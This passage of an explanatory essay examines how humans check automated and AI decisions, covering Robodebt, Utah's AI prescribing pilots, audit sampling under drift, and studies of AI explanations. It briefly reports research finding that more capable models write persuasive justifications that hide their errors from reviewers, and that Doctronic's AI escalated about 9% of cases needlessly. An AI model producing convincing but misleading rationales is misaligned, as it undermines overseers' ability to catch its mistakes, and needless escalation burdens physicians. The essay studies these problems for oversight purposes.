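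Estimates made with hindsight understate the burden of checking. Suppose 100 items are sorted from lowest to highest confidence, and the errors are at positions 3, 12, 20 and 41. Reviewing the first 20 leaves one error, which is within the limit, but a reviewer would have to know where the errors are to know to stop there. If the next batch has errors at positions 5, 15, 33 and 60, the same cut-off leaves two. Ahuja therefore set each cut-off using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

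For the plain tool, the estimate with hindsight was 37.5% and the realistic figure was 100%, about 2.7 times as much. The citing tool's figures were closer, at 40% with hindsight and 49% realistically. For the self-verifying tool, the realistic figure was lower than the estimate with hindsight, at 44% against 47%. The estimate with hindsight is supposed to be the least reviewing that keeps errors within the limit, so some of the cut-offs probably let too many errors through.

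How much time a tool saves also depends on how long each check takes. If a task takes an hour and checking it takes 10 minutes, the tool saves 50 minutes even when someone checks everything. If checking takes 55 minutes, full review saves only 5 minutes, while reviewing 49% of the output saves about 33 on average. Knowing what to skip is therefore most valuable where checking is slow. But stated confidence was almost useless for summaries of long filings, which are slow to check (its AUC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance).

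These results come from one researcher, Ahuja, who tested six tasks and chose the standards. Most of the documents were synthetic and tidier than real ones, and the calculation assumes that reviewers correct every error they read, so the real burden is probably higher. Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Every model extracted the fund terms perfectly in every set-up, but accuracy on reconciliation was only about 80%.

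Even the answer key needed checking, because one wrong entry caused two models' correct answers to be scored as wrong. None of Ahuja's automated checks caught the error, and Ahuja found it only because the result looked implausible.

### Robodebt

An organisation can also cut its checking costs by making other people do the checking. Australia's Department of Human Services did this from 2015 to 2019 with Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023.

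The department had long compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. According to the Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a mismatch used to start an inquiry. Officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required employers to say what they had paid and when. Robodebt was supposed to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, mostly without officers.

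The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software took a person's annual income from the tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. If the average was higher than what the person had declared for a fortnight, the department inferred that they had under-reported. It invited them to prove otherwise, and demanded repayment if they didn't.

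For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 between July and December, then lose her job and claim benefits from January to June, correctly declaring no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so the software would count A$13,000 as undeclared income. Her annual total is correct, but the law based her benefit on what she earned each fortnight, which an annual total can't show.

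To dispute a Robodebt claim, a welfare recipient might have needed five-year-old payslips, though the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients didn't want a former boss to know that they had been on benefits. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department had the legal power to obtain these documents itself. The department also left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

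Many people never responded to the department's letters, often because the letters had gone to an old address. The department treated their silence as confirming the averaged income figures. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. From those results, the Commission concluded that 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department went ahead, and from September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week. It had previously reviewed that many files in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, which was 76% of the people the online system had dealt with.

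Responding to the letters didn't always help either. They asked people to confirm their employer and their earnings over a period that was often the whole year. People who truthfully confirmed these details weren't told that the department would then average their earnings and might bill them based on the result.

The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this scheme. Instead, it repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, the minister who responded to the report quoted its estimate that the scheme cost about A$565 million net. The Commission also knew of several people who had killed themselves after being told they owed money.

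The cost of checking explains only part of what went wrong. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and found the scheme consistent with the law, after officials had given it false explanations. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. But the planned savings depended on removing from the process the officers who had done the checking.

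It can be fair to ask people for evidence about themselves. Ruth can attach her latest payslips to her application more easily than an officer can obtain them. But Robodebt asked for old records that people had no reason to keep, and took money from those who couldn't produce them. If Ruth's form disagrees with the payroll return, the agency can reasonably use software to ask her why. If she doesn't reply, the agency has learned nothing about her income, so an officer should contact her employer before anyone calls the discrepancy a debt.

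The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell people when they use automated decisions, explain the process in plain language, provide a clear route to a review, and make their rules available to independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider setting up a body to audit such systems. Reviews and appeals cover only the cases that people bring, but an auditor could find the same error in thousands of debts.

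### Cheaper checks

One reply, which has considerable merit, is that all of this is temporary because better tools will make checking cheaper. If the tax office had held income figures for each fortnight, software could have compared them with what people declared at almost no cost. Catalini and colleagues expect similar gains from tools that reveal errors sooner, tamper-proof records of what a system did, and simulations that train checkers. In their formula, each of these either shortens t<sub>fb</sub> or raises S<sub>nm</sub>.

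But cheaper checks don't necessarily lower the total cost. If a tool halves the cost of a check while the number of outputs grows tenfold, checking them all costs five times as much as before. AI could do the checking too, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. But Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks, so that more outputs pass without being any more reliable. They assume this effect is large and don't measure it. Ahuja's results offer a little support. The self-verifying tool was less accurate than the plain one in 11 comparisons and more accurate in 4, though that difference could be due to chance. A model that rereads its own work is also an especially weak checker, so we can't infer much from this result about checks by a different system.

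A cheap check is also useless if nobody has a reason to run it. The Australian department already knew how to verify a debt, and had been doing so 20,000 times a year. Liability can create a reason by raising B. In the earlier example, an agency that bears a tenth of the harm has a budget of $2, so it would pay for the $16 check on a home visit only if a tool cut the cost to below $2. If the agency bore all of the harm, its budget would be $20 and it would pay for the check without a new tool.

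The Australian government paid for its errors only years after it had counted the savings. A rule that the agency must prove a debt before collecting it would affect the agency's finances much sooner, because it would get no money from a debt it hadn't checked.

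## Samples in place of checking every case

An agency that can't afford to check every award can check a few hundred chosen at random and work out how often the rest could be wrong. At $20 a check, reviewing 50,000 claims would cost $1 million, and reviewing 300 would cost $6,000. A sample can meet the class condition, which concerns only how often outputs of this kind are wrong, but not the case-by-case condition.

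### What a clean sample shows

If software gets a share p of its decisions wrong, then n randomly chosen decisions are all right with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If 2% of awards were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 0.2% chance of containing no errors. An officer who reviews such a sample and finds every award correct therefore has good reason to think that the error rate is below 2%.

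The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean sample would have a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. So n × p is about 3, and the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases reviewed, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong awards in 50,000 at that limit |
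|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,480 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

The limit is the highest error rate that is reasonably plausible given the sample, and the true rate may be much lower. If a sample of 250 cases contains no errors, the limit is about 1.2%, whether the agency handles 50,000 claims or 5 million. One error raises the limit to 1.9%, and a second raises it to 2.5%.

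The calculation assumes that the reviewed cases are a random draw from the cases the software decides, that the software and its cases stay the same, and that the reviewer is right every time. Any of these assumptions can fail without the result showing it. If an officer rereads Ruth's form without looking at the payroll return, the officer will miss the swapped digits and count the form as correct. Reviewers also overlook errors in the documents they do read.

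Randomness is the easiest of the three to arrange. German tax offices, for example, pick some returns at random for an officer to examine.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions, which normally requires a licensed clinician. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a dose.

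A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The software compares the label with Surescripts, a database of prescription records, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It then applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or escalates the case to a physician.

The agreement reduced human review in three phases. Physicians would check every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription reached a pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients after it did. After that, they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum rate.

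The state has since tightened the rule for leaving the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the move. This is an improvement over pooling the groups. If blood thinners make up 4% of renewals, a pooled sample of 250 would contain about 10 of them, and 10 cases without errors are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. With 250 blood thinner cases without errors, that limit falls to 1.2%.

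However, the new rule counts prescriptions, whereas the agreement counted patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the software has misunderstood a patient's medical history, it may get all of that patient's renewals wrong. In the worst case, 250 prescriptions from 125 patients provide only as much evidence as 125 cases, and the limit is then 2.4%.

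Two other pilots use similar phases. Legion Health's pilot covers maintenance drugs for conditions such as depression and anxiety, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set numerical pass marks for it. Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI writes new prescriptions. The AI scores a patient's acne from face scans and medical history, then chooses among eight creams and gels, as HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes.

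| Pilot | Review before issue | Review afterwards | Later samples | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month | No figure in the original agreement |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, each month | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% each month | At least 95% |

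If physicians found nothing wrong in Nolla's first 100 cases, the limit would be 3%, and after 500 clean cases it would be 0.6%. But none of the pass marks requires a clean sample. Legion could pass with four disagreements in 250 requests, although the true rate of disagreement might be as high as 3.6%. It could also pass with nine disagreements in the next 1,000, where the limit would be 1.6%. If the state applied Nolla's 95% mark to the first 100 patients alone, Nolla could pass with five disagreements, and the limit would be about 10%.

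Nolla must also show that the software missed no "hard stops", the conditions that require it to block or escalate a case. These include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18. Ordinary patients provide little evidence of whether the software catches such cases. If five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and all five do, the software could still be missing up to 45% of them. Invented patients are a better test because a tester can create 1,000 pregnant ones. The state requires independent auditors to stress-test the hard stops.

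Nolla tested its system on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The company says the system agreed with doctors more than 96% of the time in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. Results from live patients are still needed because people filling in a questionnaire at home may provide worse photographs or less complete answers than those in the test cases. HealthDay's report, a month after the launch, did not give the number of patients treated.

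### Doctronic's first results

In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of all recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

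The 97% agreement rate is biased upward. Only the cases that the first physician questioned got a second reading, which could only raise the rate. A second physician reading the other 91% would presumably have questioned some of those too.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. The 1.2% limit wouldn't apply anyway, because it requires 250 cases with no errors. If there were 250 recommended renewals and every one the first physician questioned was a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate would be 12% to 13%. If only the 3% that neither physician accepted were mistakes, it would be 5% to 6%.

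The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and called the other 31%, or about 9% of all cases, overly cautious. An unnecessary escalation takes some of a physician's time, whereas a wrong renewal can injure someone, so overcaution is the better error. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That could well be sensible, but the tuned system would approve cases that the old one escalated, and the 91% figure wouldn't cover those.

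The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after the partnership began, according to the same report. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and the state would have to decide whether to extend it.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

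The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that every disagreement between the AI and a physician went through a further review and a risk assessment, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot.

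This is a good answer for the first phase, but the pilot is meant to test whether most of that review can stop. In the third phase, no physician would judge between 90% and 95% of renewals, which is what the board objects to. If the board is right that every refill needs a physician's judgement, no sample could justify the third phase.

I think the board asks too much here, because ordinary practice often falls short of what it describes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review. Utah also lets pharmacists issue an emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber. The fair comparison is with what patients would otherwise get, which is a hurried approval for some and no medicine for others.

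Still, the memorandum concedes part of the board's case. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them, but the AI has neither advantage. Missing information also does the most harm in long-term treatment, because the right dose may depend on what has changed since the last visit.

The board got some of what it wanted. The state removed two drugs from the list and set up a joint working group. Nolla met the board before its pilot was approved, and a physician the board chose oversees Nolla's reviews. This is better than Doctronic's arrangement, in which the company's own physicians did the reviews, although the state has begun an independent evaluation.

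### Agreement is not correctness

Physicians who review a renewal judge whether it is appropriate. The agreement rate is how often their judgment matches the AI's, which can differ from how often the AI is right.

A hypothetical patient with worsening kidney function takes metformin for diabetes, has collected every refill on time and reports no side effects. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy notes that a blood test of kidney function is relevant to metformin, but that dispensing records don't reliably include test results. Without a test result, the AI recommends renewal, and a physician who sees only the same information agrees. The case counts towards the 91%, even if the patient should have stopped taking the drug. Reviewing 10,000 such cases wouldn't reveal the problem either, because all of them would lack the blood test.

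The state considered requiring Doctronic to obtain patients' full medical records, but recommended a softer rule. The company must encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and must record why they decline. A strict rule would have excluded many people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, which is a reasonable objection to it. But the state could measure errors without everyone's records. It could obtain them for a random few hundred patients who consent, and have physicians review those renewals with the full history. Comparing the results with the ordinary reviews would show roughly how many errors the ordinary reviews miss, at least among patients who have records and are willing to share them.

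Disagreement between an AI and a physician is ambiguous too, since physicians disagree with one another. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy therefore asks companies, in *Regulatory Relief Process*, to compare how often the AI disagrees with physicians to a measured rate of disagreement between physicians. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other.

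This comparison is useful, but it can't separate a good system from one that shares the physicians' mistakes. Suppose that every case has a right answer, either "renew" or "don't renew", and that each physician gets 5% of cases wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, two physicians agree 90.5% of the time:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

If a physician gets 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, a perfect AI would agree with the physician 95% of the time. An AI that also gets 5% wrong, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the physician's, would agree 90.5% of the time. An AI that gets exactly the same cases wrong as the physician would agree 100% of the time, and so would look better than the perfect one. Shared mistakes are likely when both rely on the same incomplete information.

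Tracking what happens to patients avoids this problem, because an injury doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported any serious safety incident. That is mildly reassuring about the pilot as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that the AI itself is safe, since physicians had the chance to stop any dangerous renewal before the patient got the drug.

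### Rare and severe harms

An error rate counts a trivial error, such as wrongly renewing a vitamin, the same as wrongly renewing a blood thinner, which can kill. If one renewal in 5,000 led to a severe injury that a proper assessment would have prevented, a sample of 250 would contain no such case 95% of the time, and a sample of 1,250 would contain none 78% of the time. By the rule of three, it would take about 15,000 cases without such an injury to show that the rate is below one in 5,000.

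At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate means 20 severe injuries. If physicians reviewed a random 5% of renewals, they would see one of the 20 on average, with a 36% chance of seeing none. They would also have to recognise the danger from what the AI had recorded.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report any adverse outcome it learns of. Such reports can reveal rare injuries that a sample misses, but only if somebody connects the injury with the renewal. When a patient on a blood thinner has a serious bleed two months after the renewal, the bleed may look like the ordinary risk of the drug.

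Random samples are also weak evidence about people who try to deceive the software. Few such people are likely to appear among 250 ordinary patients, and once a trick becomes known, many more may use it. The state's status page mentions an outside test in which attackers found potential vulnerabilities.

A better way to deal with rare harms is to limit what the software may do. Utah excludes controlled drugs from all its prescribing pilots. It also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, after the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recommended it. The group rule wouldn't have been enough for flecainide, because 250 heart prescriptions could be almost all common blood-pressure pills and statins.

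For the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the same memorandum proposes that the software ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations before each refill, and escalate after any "yes". Patients would also see a physician after about 90 days and need current laboratory results on file. The laboratory requirement seems inconsistent with the memorandum's claim that the list of drugs excludes those requiring routine laboratory monitoring. The proposal is still sound, because these rules protect patients in every case, including those no reviewer sees.

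Nolla's creams are a much easier case for sampling. The usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so even an error rate of 3% would do limited damage, and most patients could stop using the product.

### When the evidence gets old

Once a pilot reaches its last phase, physicians review only a small sample each month. If Doctronic handled 1,000 renewals a month and physicians reviewed 5% of them, a clean month would provide 50 cases and a limit of 5.8%, which is much higher than the limit after the first 250 cases. Pooling twelve clean months would give 600 cases and a limit of 0.5%. But pooling uses January's cases as evidence about December, and the software, the patients and the guidelines may all have changed in between, which statisticians call drift.

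Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, works out how much old evidence should count in payment fraud detection if the error rate may have drifted. A model scores each transaction. Software approves transactions with low scores and blocks those with high scores, and analysts review the rest. Fraud often comes to light weeks later, when a customer disputes a payment.

In Deng's method, analysts also audit a random share of the transactions that the software would otherwise handle alone. The software may approve transactions below a given score only if

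U + L × g ≤ α

U is the upper limit on the error rate, estimated from past audits. When the audits contain no errors, it has the same form as the limit for a clean sample. L is the most the error rate could have risen per day, g is the average age of the audits in days, and α is the highest error rate the company will accept. So the company adds a penalty for age to U, and the penalty grows each day unless new audits replace the old ones.

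In one example, the company accepts fraud in up to 2% of approved payments. It has found 85 errors in 6,643 audits, a rate of 1.28%, with an upper limit of 1.906%. This is higher than an ordinary 95% limit because Deng tests many possible cut-off scores every day, and the guarantee has to cover all of them. If the error rate can't drift, the software may approve these payments, because 1.906% is below 2%. If the rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the audits' average age of 15.2 days adds 0.15 points, which raises the limit to 2.06%. The company would then have to choose a stricter cut-off and send more payments to analysts.

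Deng tried the method on three sets of real transactions and one set of synthetic applications for bank accounts. The table gives the share of decisions that the method certified for automation. Drift is a percentage of the accepted error rate, so 1% drift means 0.02 percentage points a day for the online payments.

| Decisions (length of a period) | No drift | 0.5% per period | 1% per period | 2.5% per period | 5% per period | 10% per period |
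|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments (day) | 84.4% | 71.1% | 53.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Card payments (hour) | 67.4% | 56.5% | 40.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Bitcoin transactions (time step) | 81.3% | 77.9% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Account applications (month) | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since drift of 1% an hour is far faster than 1% a month. But for online payments, assuming the error rate could rise by just 0.05 points a day was enough to remove nearly all of the automation, even though the transactions were the same at every level of drift.

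Drift of 10% had little effect on the account applications, although Deng had predicted that it would end automation there too. The evidence was only about a month old, so drift used up a tenth of the accepted error rate, and the audits had left a margin seven to nine times that size. Old evidence can therefore remain sufficient when the original margin was wide.

Someone has to choose L, which is difficult. Deng proves that past audits can't certify today's error rate without some assumption about drift. Today's outcomes haven't arrived yet, so whatever the audits found, the payments approved today might all be honest or all be fraudulent. Deng also tried to estimate the drift from earlier data, but the audits were so sparse that the estimates were roughly 8 to 16 times the accepted error rate, making them useless for setting a limit.

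A company that underestimates drift can approve unsafe software, and one that overestimates it to be cautious will often refuse good software. Deng simulated systems whose error rate had drifted just above the accepted level. When the company assumed no drift, the method approved such a system up to 99.96% of the time. With the correct assumption, it did so at most 4% of the time. Assuming one and a half times the true drift reduced this to 0.05%, but the method then approved only 1.2% of the safe systems, compared with 29.5% under the correct assumption.

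These results come from public datasets in which Deng already knew which transactions were fraudulent. Deng simulated the audits and delays, and no analysts took part. Some results also depended heavily on chance. For the card payments, the certified share without drift ranged from about 33% to 96%, depending on which transactions the simulation audited. I trust the general pattern more than any of the percentages.

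### How much to sample

More auditing can reduce the total work for analysts. For the online payments, with outcomes arriving after three days and no drift, analysts had to review 27.0% of transactions when the audit rate was 5%. At an audit rate of 10%, they reviewed 23.2%, because the extra evidence let the software handle more payments alone. At 20% and 30%, the audits added more work than they saved, and the total rose to 29.5% and then 37.6%.

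Delay makes auditing less productive because the results of the analysts' work are already old when they arrive. With a 10% audit rate for card payments, automatic decisions were available 25.4% of the time when outcomes were immediate, but only 2.9% when outcomes took seven hours to arrive.

Deng also found that the rate of fraud could be a poor guide to the money lost. Among approved card payments, the average fraudulent payment was about three times the size of the average payment. Among Bitcoin transactions, the fraudulent ones were smaller than average. A company that wants to limit its losses should therefore audit large payments more often, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The same reasoning would lead Utah to review more than 10% of renewals for blood thinners and less than 10% of those for vitamins.

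Outside drift is hard to predict, but an organisation usually knows when it has changed its own software. After a change, the cautious response is to start counting reviews from zero. For Ruth's agency, 250 new reviews at $20 each cost $5,000, a small expense if it happens once a year. If the agency updated its software every week, they would cost $260,000 a year, and sampling would lose much of its advantage.

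When an update changes few decisions, the agency can spend less by running the old and new versions on the same 50,000 claims and having officers check only the awards that differ. If 200 differ, the checks cost $4,000 and cover every error that the update introduced in the 50,000 claims. The old sample still gives an upper limit on the errors that both versions share, provided that the claims haven't changed too. The agency's contract should require the supplier to give notice of every change, because otherwise the agency won't know when to make the comparison.

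## When checking a stated rationale shows that a decision is right

A sample can show that about 2% of awards are wrong without showing whether Ruth's is one of them. An officer who wants to check her award in particular has her file and the stated rationale that came with it: "Income below the limit; care costs indicate hardship." Reading that sentence takes a few seconds, so it is tempting to treat reading it as the check. There are three separate questions to ask about it:

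- **Are its claims true?** Ruth's income may not be what the form says.
- **Do the claims support the decision?** Her care costs could be real and still not amount to hardship.
- **Did they produce the decision?** The software might have granted the $150 because of her postcode and composed the sentence afterwards.

A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. Faithfulness matters for legal rights to an explanation, as in the EU Court of Justice's 2025 Dun & Bradstreet judgment, and language models often give unfaithful reasons. But an officer who only wants to know whether the award is right needs to know whether the rationale's claims are true and whether they support the award. Software can check one without the other. The logic solver, for example, tested whether California's reasons supported its food-benefit decisions without checking whether the income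 figures were true.

### Explanations that let a person check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let someone check the answer. They count an explanation as helpful only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which they call complementary performance. When the AI is better than the person, a person who accepts more of its answers makes fewer mistakes. Without this standard, almost any persuasive explanation would therefore look useful in such cases, even if the AI would have done better alone.

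When people can verify the answers, even a poor adviser is useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right 80% of the time, while the AI is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and works out the rest herself:

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Fok and Weld collected 29 experimental results. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did better when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

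Most of the 24 used feature highlights, which show the factors that weighed most in the AI's prediction. A judge might see that a defendant's age raised the predicted risk of reoffending. She can confirm the age, but that doesn't help her determine whether this defendant will reoffend. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, software classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The reviewer did praise the effects, but went on to call the film terrible.

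The five successes included a highlighted path through a maze and passages that answered factual questions. If software gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a reliable biography that confirms it, the reader needs nothing else to check the answer. The film review also had a few highlighted words, but they were not enough to show that the answer was right.

Five out of five is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies had been published. Two of the results come from multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written rationales. Fok and Weld classed the ordinary rationale, which failed, as not allowing verification, and an interactive one, which succeeded, as allowing it. That distinction may be sound, but it would be more convincing if someone had drawn it before seeing the results.

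### Why a certificate need not be faithful

A program might guess from a maze's appearance that it has a way through, and then draw a path to justify the guess. The path would be an unfaithful account of how the program reached its answer, but anyone who followed it to the exit would still know the answer was right. Fok and Weld compare this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people often reach an answer by fast intuition and come up with the reasons afterwards.

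A faithful explanation can also be useless for checking. The complete list of weights in a large linear model shows exactly how the model reached its prediction, but no officer could use thousands of weights to check whether the prediction is true.

Fok and Weld limit this argument to a decision considered in isolation. Over many decisions, faithful explanations may help people learn what a system is good at. The argument is also much stronger for solving a maze than for judging hardship. A path to the exit leaves out nothing that could change the answer, but an officer who reads that care costs indicate hardship has to trust that the software's explanation includes everything important.

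### Measuring whether errors show

A reader who accepts every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time will be right 90% of the time without checking anything. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure on which this reader can't score well. It divides answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a reader judged it correctly without seeing a justification. The score is the average, across the four groups, of how often readers judge the answers correctly when they see the justification.

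Suppose that software decides 100 claims and gets 90 right. An officer judges each award without a rationale, and then with one.

| Award | Officer's judgement without the rationale | Awards | Judged correctly with the rationale | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Right | Rejected | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Right | Accepted | 80 | 76 | 0.95 |

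The officer's overall accuracy rises from 84% to 88%, so the rationales appear to help. But she now catches three of the ten wrong awards instead of four. The balanced score is

(0 + 0.75 + 0.90 + 0.95) / 4 = 0.65

A perfect score is 1. An officer who accepted everything would score 0.5, and so would one who ignored the rationales and repeated her earlier judgements.

Zhu and colleagues tested 19 undergraduates on competition mathematics problems, without calculators or scratch paper. Each student judged eight answers without a justification and eight with the model's justification. Their accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is far too small to show that the justifications did harm, and the results are also compatible with a gain of a few percentage points. The students had passed a mathematics test to take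 part and could often work out the answer themselves, so they may have had little need for the justifications.

For the larger comparisons, three small language models replaced the human readers. They agreed moderately with the students, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More accurate models tended to write justifications that scored lower. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, OLMo2-7B got 56% right and its justifications scored 0.654, while DeepSeek-V3 got 83% right and its justifications scored 0.563.

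The difference came from the wrong answers. Of those the AI readers had accepted without a justification, they rejected 48% for OLMo2-7B after seeing one, but only 5% for DeepSeek-V3. Of those they had rejected without a justification, they still rejected 84% for OLMo2-7B after seeing one, but only 28% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of that drop may be due to the set-up, since the readers could reason before judging a bare answer but had to judge a justified one immediately.

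Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes models more persuasive, which makes their errors harder to see. Another possible explanation is that a better model makes its remaining mistakes on harder questions, where any reader would struggle. Llama4-Maverick was an exception on the competition mathematics problems, where it was 90% accurate and had the highest score of the seven models. Still, an agency that switches to a more accurate model should not assume that officers will catch the same share of the remaining errors.

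Adding new information to the justifications improved the scores, but rewriting them in a clearer style did not reliably do so, and neither did making the less confident ones sound uncertain. For mathematics, comparing the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointing out disagreements raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and mark the errors raised them by 0.03 to 0.09. With factual questions, though, the stronger model has done most of the checking, and the reader mainly has to decide whether to believe it.

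Layout may matter more to people than to software. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people solutions to school mathematics problems, most with a planted error. People who saw the steps as an interactive diagram detected 85.6% of errors, compared with 73.5% for those who saw plain text, and were about seven seconds faster per question. Both formats contained the same reasoning and everything needed to find an error, so a better layout only had to make the mistake easier to see.

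### When the explanation replaces the evidence

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers made about 30% of the answers wrong, for example by giving Alberta as the location of a study in Scotland. One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm matched most closely to the answer, and the third saw only an AI's explanation. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published averages for accuracy and acceptance.

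| What people saw | Time per answer | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 40% |

The three groups were equally confident, and the differences in their overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people who read the AI's explanations missed most of the errors. Accepting nearly every answer barely lowered their overall accuracy, because most answers were right. People who read the retrieved paragraphs made the opposite mistake, rejecting more right answers than the other groups did. For Ruth's agency, that would mean extra work for officers, which is usually better than missed errors.

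The design put the explanations at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. An honest second opinion might have worked better. But a rationale that software writes for its own decision is also a one-sided argument, and an officer may well mistake it for a check.

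*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used problems that readers could not easily check. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

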